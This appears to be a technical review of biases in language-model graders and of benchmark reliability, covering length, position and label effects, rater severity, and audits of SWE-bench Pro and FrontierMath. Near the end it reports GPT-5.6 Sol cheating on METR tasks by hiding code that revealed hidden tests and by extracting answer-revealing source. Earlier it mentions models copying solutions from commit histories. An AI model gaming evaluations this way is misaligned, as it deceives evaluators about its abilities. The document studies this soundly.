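The paired design measures the whole effect of elaboration on the verdicts. If the extra clauses actually made an answer one unit better, the model would fit just as well, but the estimate of c would be one unit too high. This cannot happen in the Moon pools, because the experimenters defined quality as a count of true and false statements. On other tasks, someone has to check that the longer version is no better.

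### When length tracks quality

Xu and colleagues also tried corrections on three existing datasets that were not designed to make length irrelevant. One of them, LLMBar, contains 419 pairs of answers with human verdicts. In some of its subsets, the worse answer is deliberately more attractive on the surface. In the Neighbor subset, GPT-4o mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while people preferred it in 13%. Correcting for length and formatting raised the grader's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. Agreement rose from 63% to 80% in another such subset and barely changed on ordinary pairs, where the grader and people chose the longer answer about equally often.

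For LLMBar, however, the researchers fitted the correction to the human verdicts, so the results don't show that it would work without them. In Neighbor, a grader that always chose the shorter answer would have agreed with people about 87% of the time, so the correction may amount to little more than that rule.

On SummEval, people tended to score longer summaries higher. The correction had no labels to learn from, and it removed part of that real advantage as if it were bias. Over 20 articles, recall of the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, recall of the best two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm because GPT-4 produced the reference ranking and may itself be biased towards long answers.

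In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction started to do harm when the correlation between quality and elaboration reached about 0.5 in the standard setting, with c = 1 and 30 answers. This threshold was 0.22 for a mildly biased grader (c = 0.5) and 0.60 for a very biased one (c = 3), because removing a larger bias is worth a larger loss of real quality.

The threshold also fell to 0.22 when the pool had 15 answers instead of 30, probably because chance patterns in a small pool make the estimate of c less reliable. The correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79 even when the simulated grader had no bias.

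### A rule for turning the correction on

On a new task, an evaluator does not know how quality correlates with elaboration. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest collecting a few trusted comparisons, from people or a stronger grader, and applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. Their low activation rates suggest that, in practice, the correction stayed off when the two rankings agreed equally well.

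They tested the rule with five graders and 60 pools, drawing 100 samples of trusted comparisons for each pool. This gave 6,000 decisions per sample size. The recall figures below are for pools where elaboration was empty and correcting for it was the right choice.

| Trusted comparisons | Correction on when it should be | Correction on when it should be off | Recall with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
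| 5 | 22% | 2 decisions | 0.67 |
| 10 | 34% | none | 0.70 |
| 20 | 49% | none | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59% | none | 0.76 |
| 60 | 51% | none | 0.74 |

The rule made almost no harmful decisions, but the 100 samples from each pool are not independent, so the sample size is 60 pools. With no errors in 60 pools, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. With five comparisons, the two errors affected two pools, and the upper bound was 11.5%.

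The rule also missed much of the possible gain in recall. Never correcting would have given a recall of about 0.61 in these pools, and correcting every time would have raised it to 0.85. With 40 trusted comparisons, the rule achieved a little over 60% of that gain.

Forty comparisons from a strong grader cost about $0.14, ten times as much as GPT-4o mini's own verdicts on a pool. An evaluator can spread that cost by reusing the decision on similar pools, as long as the relationship between length and quality stays the same. But if the strong grader is also biased toward elaboration, its comparisons will favour the uncorrected ranking, and the rule will leave the bias in place.

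### Checking that an edit leaves quality unchanged

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports a human evaluation of whether edited answers were as good as the originals. Of the seven kinds of edit it describes, four left the body of the answer untouched. The other three rewrote the body to change its length, tone or appeal to authority, and the evaluation found no measurable change in perceived quality.

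People and graders can react quite differently to the same edit. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple way to format headings, lists and bold text. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap for the most biased graders is too large to attribute to chance.

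Graders differed even in whether they preferred longer or shorter answers. When Soumik expanded answers to almost three times their original length, Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer version, with a score of 0.44 on the same measure, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, with a score of −0.12. When the shorter answer had been cut off, each of the five graders chose the complete version in at least 88% of 25 pairs.

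Rewriting an answer can change more than the intended attribute. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote each answer twice, once to add the attribute and once to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. They varied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute. Language-model graders chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

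Lists gave a different result. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. These models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs. A shared preference for lists is a legitimate part of the score if the benchmark is meant to predict which answers people like, but it is a bias if the benchmark is meant to measure factual accuracy.

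### Reversing the order

Measurements of position effects disagree, even though these effects should be the easiest to measure because swapping two answers leaves their content unchanged. In the Moon pools, GPT-4o mini had a κ of −0.84, which means it would pick the first of two equally good answers only 30% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) also found that the model preferred the second answer when comparing SummEval summaries. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. That count shows a position bias only if the first answers were no better on average than the second ones.

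Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no position effect in the Moon pools, with a κ of 0.05, but in *BayesJudge* order affected its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on one. A position effect measured on one task may therefore be useless for correcting verdicts on another.

Tests with identical answers can also miss position effects, because a grader that recognises two copies can call a tie instead of choosing by position. Soumik found almost no position effect in five graders that compared two copies of the same answer and could call a tie. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), graders also declared a tie whenever the two answers were identical plain text, but the order affected their verdicts when one of the answers displayed citations.

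Order can matter even when a grader marks one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which the scoring instructions listed the five possible marks, and found that graders favoured marks in certain positions. In 8 of 12 comparisons, the average of ten verdicts agreed with people better when the orders were balanced than when the order was fixed. The other four comparisons were inconclusive. The improvement occurred with strongly biased graders.

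### Changing the claimed author

Experimenters can also credit an unchanged text to a different author. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version in each style. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which passage in each pair matched the style better.

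| Labels on the passages | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and the people's by 13.7. Each passage appears under both labels, so the algebra that separates position from quality also works here. Averaging the log-odds from the last two rows cancels the effect of the labels and implies that, without labels, people would choose GPT-4's passage 55% of the time and models 47%. Both figures are close to the rates in the first row, so a constant label effect in log-odds describes these averages well. People's choices shifted too, so trusted labels should come from people who don't know who wrote the answers.

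A label can produce self-preference even in graders that show little without one. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the graders, and excluded two graders whose marks hardly varied, average self-preference was close to zero.

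The researchers then told the graders that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Selections labeled as the grader's own received an average mark of about 4.9, and those labeled as another model's received 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten graders gave higher marks under the "own" label. Because the same selection appeared under both labels, its quality cannot explain the difference.

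Label effects can differ from one text to the next. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing quality of four of his own documents from 0 to 10. Each document appeared under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude", and the models gave 10,944 marks in total. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a document 0.10 points less under Claude's name than under a rival model's. But it scored one document 0.75 points higher under Claude's name, and the other three 0.56, 0.49 and 0.09 points lower.

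A second experiment with 90 texts written by language models confirmed the pattern. All three graders gave marks that were on average 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a model's name than under a person's. Consistent effects like this accounted for a little over 60% of the variance due to labels for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rest of that variance came from label effects that differed from text to text. How the grader receives the text may also matter. In a small exploratory test on one document, Popov found that putting Claude's name on it raised the mark Claude gave by 0.7 points when the text was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.3 when Claude opened the text as an uploaded file.

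This is a problem for any correction that uses one coefficient for all texts, including the one from the paired design. That correction would add about a tenth of a point to every mark Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the four documents under Claude's name. This would slightly increase the 0.75-point bonus and leave most of the two large penalties in place.

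## Grader effects estimated from existing judging data

Most judging data come from ordinary evaluations, in which nobody has swapped labels or written two versions of an answer. An analyst can fit a statistical model to such data to estimate which graders are stricter than others, which ones contradict themselves, and where their marks differ from the model's predictions. The analyst also has to decide whose marks are right before calling a grader too strict.

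### Three studies and their references

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness. The comments came from a collection that 11,143 people had already rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing. Their study, Sunkavalli's pre-registered audit of essay graders, and the analysis of summary ratings in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* all use many-facet Rasch models but measure severity against different baselines.

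| Study | Marks | Reference | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and Boudol | Nine models rated up to 5,990 comments | Comment scores and question difficulties estimated from human ratings | Nearly every model rated every comment |
| Sunkavalli | 12 models marked 977 Portuguese essays three times each | One human score per essay | Every model marked every essay |
| *Beyond Score Alignment* | 17 models and eight people rated 1,600 summaries | None in common, since people and models have separate scales centred on zero | Every model rated every summary |

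The models in each study marked the same material, so comparisons between them do not depend on a few linking answers. Sunkavalli got the same order of strictness from raw averages as from two fitting methods. The human hate-speech ratings are sparser because nobody could rate all 50,070 comments. That scale was built on a set of 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each.

*Beyond Score Alignment* cannot show whether the models were stricter than the people, because centring both scales on zero removes any difference between the two groups. The paper also fits both groups together, linking them through the summaries they both graded, but it uses that fit only to check its results on individual summaries.

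### Severity relative to people

Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated the models' severities and rating thresholds. On this scale, a more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with severities ranging from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings were about 3.6 times those of a rater with severity zero.

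The researchers also fitted the models' ratings alone. This ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.92, but it could not have shown that all nine models were more inclined than people to see hatefulness. To compare question difficulties across the two scales, Sachdeva and Boudol had to assume that one question, about the comment's sentiment, was equally difficult for people and models. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and mass killing then looked harder for the models. Choosing a different question for this assumption would shift all the difficulties by the same amount, so the spacing between questions is stronger evidence than their positions.

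A model can disagree with the human reference without being wrong. About 88% of both people and models agreed that one comment about disabled people called for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models said it called for the deliberate killing of a large group. The human-anchored fit treats this difference as model severity. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the question more literally, which some would consider the better reading.

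The same problem affects the test for bias towards particular groups. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than each model's general severity predicted. The models may be oversensitive to such comments, or the human annotators may have underrated them.

Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays have a weaker reference, since each has a single score from an online correction platform and no record of who gave it. The 1,400 English essays are more informative because two trained people marked each one. The two markers' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient models were 15% to 33% of the range apart. This exaggerates the difference because it compares the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people. Measured by standard deviation, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

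### How well severity estimates carry over

A model's severity can change with the wording of its instructions or the order of its questions. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring guide, the models' ranking by severity stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, and most models became more severe. The change was statistically significant for four of them, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings fell by 24% to 46%.

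New versions of a model can differ even more. On the same Portuguese essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave marks 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on the 1,000-point scale, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave marks 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its pupils' marks fall even if their writing hadn't changed. Sunkavalli found that having both versions mark the same 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

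Correcting for a model's severity adjusts its average mark but leaves much of the error. Subtracting each model's average error, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, including errors in the human scores.

Severity also had little effect on which models agreed best with people. Sunkavalli had predicted that correcting for severity would reorder the models, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed smaller effects.

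### Inconsistency and misfit

Marking the same essays repeatedly makes it possible to separate random inconsistency from stable disagreement. In the Portuguese data, differences between runs made up 7.8% of the variance in marks, severity made up 16.7%, and the models' stable disagreements about particular essays made up 14.3%. Averaging repeated marks reduces only the variance between runs. Much of that variance came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of it, depending on the model.

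Fit statistics compare the squared gaps between actual and predicted marks with those expected by chance. A value of 1 means the two match. Sunkavalli's values ran from 0.11 to 0.78, so the marks were more predictable than the many-facet model allows. Each grader had given its five marks for an essay in a single reply, and a good general impression may have raised all five, which testers call a halo effect. Five marks linked in this way contain less information than five independent ones, so Sunkavalli calculated margins of error by resampling whole essays. Asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the leftover correlation between the marks.

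These leftover correlations depend on which other raters are included in the fit. For the same two pairs of trained human raters, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted people alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the fit included language models. An earlier comparison across different sets of essays suggested that the models had a stronger halo effect than people, but fitting both together on the same essays reversed that result.

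*Beyond Score Alignment* uses the average size of the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted marks, to measure how hard a summary is to judge. People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37), but much less about which judgments were hard (0.15). Using only the three expert raters and the seven largest models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the one for difficulty was still only 0.09. The models had more trouble than people judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, and less trouble judging whether it was coherent.

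A large residual can occur even when raters agree and mark correctly, because the fitted model gives each summary a single level of quality for all four criteria. If a summary is fluent but false, and every rater marks it accordingly, the model will predict middling marks on both criteria, which are too low for fluency and too high for accuracy.

### The MT-Bench decomposition

Katoch and colleagues jointly fitted a Bradley-Terry model with bias terms to paired verdicts from MT-Bench and a many-facet model to its single-answer scores. Both models share one ability parameter for each system. The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies for two equally good answers.

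| Term | Estimate | Printed 95% interval | Implied result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | The first answer wins 46% of the time |
| Length | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | An answer one standard deviation longer wins 54% |
| Same family | +0.411 | None | An answer from GPT-4's family wins 60% |

The interval for position probably contains a misprint. As printed, it includes zero, which contradicts the paper's claim of statistical significance. The upper end may be missing a minus sign. The lower end is 0.088 below the estimate, so if the interval is symmetrical, like the one for length, the upper end should be near −0.077. With a minus sign added, the interval would exclude zero.

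Katoch and colleagues also do not list the judges, so it is unclear who they were. The paper describes the data as judged by GPT-4, yet it reports that the position effect varied across judges with a standard deviation of 0.337, which would require more than one judge. If that figure is right and the effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten judges favoured the first answer, even though the average judge favoured the second.

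The fit includes a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. Without it, the three terms would fare differently:

- The paired verdicts determine an overall position effect if at least one pair appeared in both orders. The orders were unbalanced, with claude-v1 usually second and llama-13b usually first, so ignoring position would distort their estimated abilities.
- They also determine the length coefficient if the length of each system's answers varies, though not whether the longer answers deserved to win.
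- The paired verdicts cannot determine the same-family coefficient if GPT-4 was the only judge, because each system's family never changes.

The single-answer scores could supply the missing information about family, but they would change what the coefficient means. In the paper's equations, the family term appears only in the paired part. If GPT-4's single scores put its own family 1 unit ahead and its paired verdicts put it 1.4 units ahead, the fit would attribute 0.4 units to family bias, assuming that a unit means the same in both parts. If GPT-4 overrated its family by a full unit in both kinds of judgment, the coefficient would miss that unit. Elsewhere, the paper lists family bias among the parameters for the single scores too. In that case, only the penalty would determine how the fit divides the family's lead between bias and capability. If judges from outside the family took part,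 the coefficient would measure GPT-4's favouritism relative to theirs.

The reported corrections are also puzzling. A positive family coefficient should lower the estimated abilities of the favoured systems relative to the others, yet the paper reports the largest upward corrections for systems affiliated with the judge's provider. The other terms or the single scores may have outweighed the family term, but the paper does not explain this.

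The rankings with and without bias correction had a rank correlation of 0.80, which suggests that the correction reversed the order of about one pair of systems in ten. Katoch and colleagues did not compare either ranking with trusted labels, so this shows that the correction affects the ranking but not that it improves it.

The true ranking is known in their simulations of 30 systems. They tested six ways of scheduling comparisons, with single scores making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the data, and ran 50 trials of each combination. The combined model recovered the ranking from fewer judgments than raw win rates or average scores in almost all settings. Its advantage was largest when some systems met much more often than others, where the simpler methods levelled off well below it. The paper does not give the size of the simulated biases or the mix of grader families, so these results cannot show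 whether the MT-Bench data were enough to determine the family coefficient.

### Using human ratings to measure self-preference

An analyst can try to separate self-preference from quality by comparing a grader's scores for answers that people rate equally. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings this way in its statistical method for measuring self-bias. Suppose people give two answers 4 points each, but a grader gives 4.5 to the one its own model wrote and 4 to the other. If the same gap appears across many such pairs, the estimated self-preference is half a point.

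The estimate assumes that people and graders reward the same qualities. But a grader might reward detail in any system's answers while people ignore it. If the grader's own answers are more detailed, it will seem to favour itself, even though it would give a rival's equally detailed answer the same bonus. *Play Favorites* cites work by Stureborg and colleagues in which language models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them. A model's own writing is likely to be predictable to it, so this tendency could produce self-preference even if the grader doesn't recognise its own work.

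Chae and colleagues ran a sentence-selection experiment that removed differences in writing style. Without labels, and after adjusting for quality and severity, graders slightly disfavored their own selections. This is consistent with style causing much of the self-preference in other studies, although choosing sentences is a very different task from writing.

As with the preference for lists, whether a grader's preference for detail counts as bias depends on the benchmark's purpose. If the benchmark measures factual accuracy, the human raters may be the biased ones, and holding their ratings fixed would make an accurate grader look biased.

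Random errors in the human ratings can also create apparent self-preference. Suppose a fair grader's own model writes answers that are one point better on average, and half of the variation in human ratings within each system is noise. A regression that adjusts for the human ratings will remove only half of this real advantage, and the other half-point will appear as bias. Averaging several human ratings per answer would shrink this error.

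Awuni and colleagues' comparison between families doesn't require a trusted score for every answer or depend on human taste. Their graders never judge their own answers, so the study measures favouritism towards a family rather than towards a grader's own work.

### How much of a score comes from the system

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much graders disagree about systems, whatever the reason. Nine language models marked answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) on a scale of 0 to 5, three times each. The items came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and a new set of items that Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. The new set used a slightly different group of systems.

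The repeated marks were almost useless at first for measuring the graders' consistency, because a service between the experiment and the models had saved earlier replies and was returning them. As a result, 99.8% of the repeats were identical, which could be mistaken for near-perfect consistency.

Differences between systems accounted for only 4.5% of the variance in marks on MT-Bench and 4.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.6% on the new set and 19.2% on Arena-Hard. Some of the remaining variance is harmless. If all the systems answer the same items and face the same graders, a hard item or a strict grader lowers every system's average equally. What can distort a comparison is an interaction with the system. Let V(si) be the variance due to systems doing unusually well or badly on particular items, V(sg) the variance due to particular graders favouring particular systems, V(sig) the variance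 specific to combinations of all three, and V(e) the variance between runs. With n items, m graders and r runs, the error variance of a system's average is

**V(si)/n + V(sg)/m + V(sig)/(nm) + V(e)/(nmr)**

Adding items reduces every term except V(sg)/m. If a grader consistently marks system A 0.3 points higher than other graders would, then with more items its average mark for A will converge to a value 0.3 points above theirs.

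Anand expresses precision as reliability, the share of the variance in systems' averages that comes from real differences between them. Here "real" means common to the graders, whether or not it is deserved. With V(s) for the variance between systems, one grader and unlimited items, reliability can reach at most

**V(s) / (V(s) + V(sg))**

On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.600 with all nine graders, which included a deliberately weak grader, an outdated one, and a second copy of one grader accessed through a different service. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798. The other three sets had ceilings between 0.71 and 0.79 with nine graders and between 0.83 and 0.93 with six. A benchmark's reliability figure therefore depends on which graders someone might reasonably have used.

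Anand's variance estimates for MT-Bench, using all nine graders, imply that a difference between two systems must exceed the following thresholds to be distinguishable from noise at the 95% level.

| Design, one run each | Threshold on the 0 to 5 scale |
|---|---|
| One grader, 30 items | 0.63 |
| One grader, 80 items | 0.54 |
| One grader, unlimited items | 0.47 |
| Two graders, 30 items | 0.48 |
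| Nine graders, 30 items | 0.33 |

Adding a second grader helps about as much as adding an unlimited number of items. Even so, a real difference equal to the threshold would be missed about half of the time. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on this scale, and all were below 0.54. Those improvements may still be real. The threshold allows for the possibility that a different grader would have disagreed, so it is stricter than some of the claims require, such as a claim only that GPT-4 scores the new system higher.

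### What lies behind the disagreement

Self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of V(sg), but it could still be large where it occurs. Even if all nine graders were also among the tested models, only 27 of the 378 combinations of system and grader would involve a grader marking its own model, so a large bias in those combinations would add little to V(sg). In a separate panel of five open-weight models, graders from different families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family.

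Anand's main experiment used one general scoring guide for every item. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 10-point scale and include reference answers for some questions, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same systems, items and graders. The number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs fell from 18 to 3.

Asking graders to pick the better of two answers nearly eliminated the disagreement. In a smaller experiment, four graders compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline in both orders, and the ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1). But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median published improvement in win rate of 7 points.

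A bias that all the graders share, such as overrating long answers, does not change V(sg) and is counted as a real difference between systems. Length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the three public item sets, although some of the longer answers may have deserved their scores.

Anand used SummEval to check whether more reliable scores agreed better with expert opinion. Going from one grader and 10 items to nine graders and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The graders' three highest-ranked systems matched the experts' top three only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance, and adding graders or items did not improve the match.

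## Audits of benchmarks and disputed scoring rules

A coding task that rejects correct programs will look difficult in a statistical fit to the scores. Someone has to read and attempt the task to tell whether it is broken or hard. OpenAI and Epoch AI did this in 2026 for two widely quoted benchmarks, and each found faults in roughly a third or more of the items.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

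SWE-bench Pro tests whether a system can add features to real software projects. The system reads a description of the feature, writes the code, and gets credit if the code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it considered contaminated. It withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

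An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected each flagged task several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and they found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the share at about 30% and describes four main faults:

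- Strict tests demand details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working code.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Misleading instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete code passes.

Scores can exceed 70% even though 30% of the tasks are broken, and one has already reached 80.3%. The first three faults make a task harder to pass, but not impossible. A system may guess the missing detail, remember the project's original code, or find the solution in the project's files. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.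 Low-coverage tests raise scores because they make a task easier to pass.

If 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, a system that scores 80.3% passed between about 72% and 100% of the sound tasks and at least 34% of the broken ones. The lower bound for sound tasks assumes the system passed every broken task, so the other 50.3 points came from the 70% of tasks that are sound (50.3/70, or about 72%). If it instead passed every sound task, the remaining 10.3 points came from broken tasks, which means it passed about 34% of those (10.3/30).

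These limits change little if we use either of the audit's two counts instead.

| Broken tasks | Success rate on sound tasks | Least share of broken tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and researcher) | 73% to 100% | 28% |
| 219 (30%) | 72% to 100% | 34% |
| 249 (engineers) | 70% to 100% | 42% |

By the engineers' count, the system passed at least 105 broken tasks. Low test coverage, which makes passing easier, was the most common complaint for only about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. At least 36 of the passes must therefore have come on tasks whose main fault should have made passing harder. Either the system guessed, remembered or copied what the tests required, or the engineers were too quick to call some tasks broken.

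The capability range starts 0.9 units above the difficulty of the sound tasks and has no upper limit. The progress over the eight months is more certain. A system that scores 23.3% passes at most 33% of the sound tasks, even if it fails all the broken ones, so the success rate on sound tasks rose by at least 39 percentage points.

The calculation holds whichever tasks the system passed, but it assumes that every task counts equally and that the audit found the right share of broken tasks. The reviewers looked only at the 286 flagged tasks, and some of the other 445 may be broken too. If the true share were 40%, the lower limit on the system's pass rate for sound tasks would fall to 67%, and the system would have passed at least half of the broken ones. The filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have caught tests that reject good code more reliably than tests that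 accept bad code. Finally, OpenAI ran the audit, and its own models compete on this benchmark.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

Answer keys can be wrong even when experts write them. Expert mathematicians wrote the answer key for FrontierMath, and a program checks each answer against it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

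If all 19 faulty problems had rejected correct answers, a system that solved everything in the old Tier 4 would have scored 62%. The real loss was probably smaller, since some errors may not have affected the verdicts. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary on a digital agency's blog, reports that all scores rose while rankings stayed mostly the same. One would expect this if the faulty problems had lowered most systems' scores by about the same number of points.

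The source of an error determines whether old answers can be regraded. In an earlier case, from January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, which it describes in the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could keep the systems' old answers and grade them again. Five entries turned out to have solved the problem: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other fault was in the problem statement, so the systems had worked on the wrong question. Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only two got it right.

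A single remaining error can matter a great deal for the strongest systems, because capability estimates are very sensitive near the ceiling. Going from 21 to 22 correct answers out of 43 raises a system's log-odds by 0.09. Going from 41 to 42 raises them from 3.0 to 3.7, about eight times as much, and one bad answer key could account for that entire difference between two systems.

Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the other 41. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 98%, which would be 40 of the 41. Going from 39 to 40 correct answers also adds about 0.7 units. If the answer key for the remaining problem were wrong, Astra might already deserve a perfect score. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This may give OpenAI's models an advantage that correcting the answer keys wouldn't remove.

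### Cheating and METR's time horizon

Evaluators can also agree on everything a system did and still disagree on how to score it. This happened when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert takes. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI can keep going. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the horizon is estimated. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as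 tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how those attempts are scored.

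| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

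A simplified example shows how a moderate disagreement about how to score long tasks becomes a very large one about the time horizon. Suppose a system succeeds in 90% of its attempts at one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, the longest available, it succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. Assume its log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles.

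| Treatment of cheating attempts | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Discard | 57% | 24 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 91 hours |

The success rate on long tasks rises by less than a factor of two, but the time horizon rises by a factor of nine. A higher success rate on the 16-hour tasks moves the crossing point to the right and also flattens the curve, which moves the crossing point further. In the last two rows, the crossing point is beyond the longest task, so the time horizon estimate relies on the curve keeping the same shape where there are no data.

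Having few long tasks makes this worse. If the example had only five 16-hour tasks, each would contribute 20 points to the success rate, and the choice of how to score cheating on one or two of them could produce the whole range in the table. Discarding attempts reduces the data further. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the extremely wide interval. METR had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also declines to report a 99% time horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could affect it much more than horizons at lower success rates.

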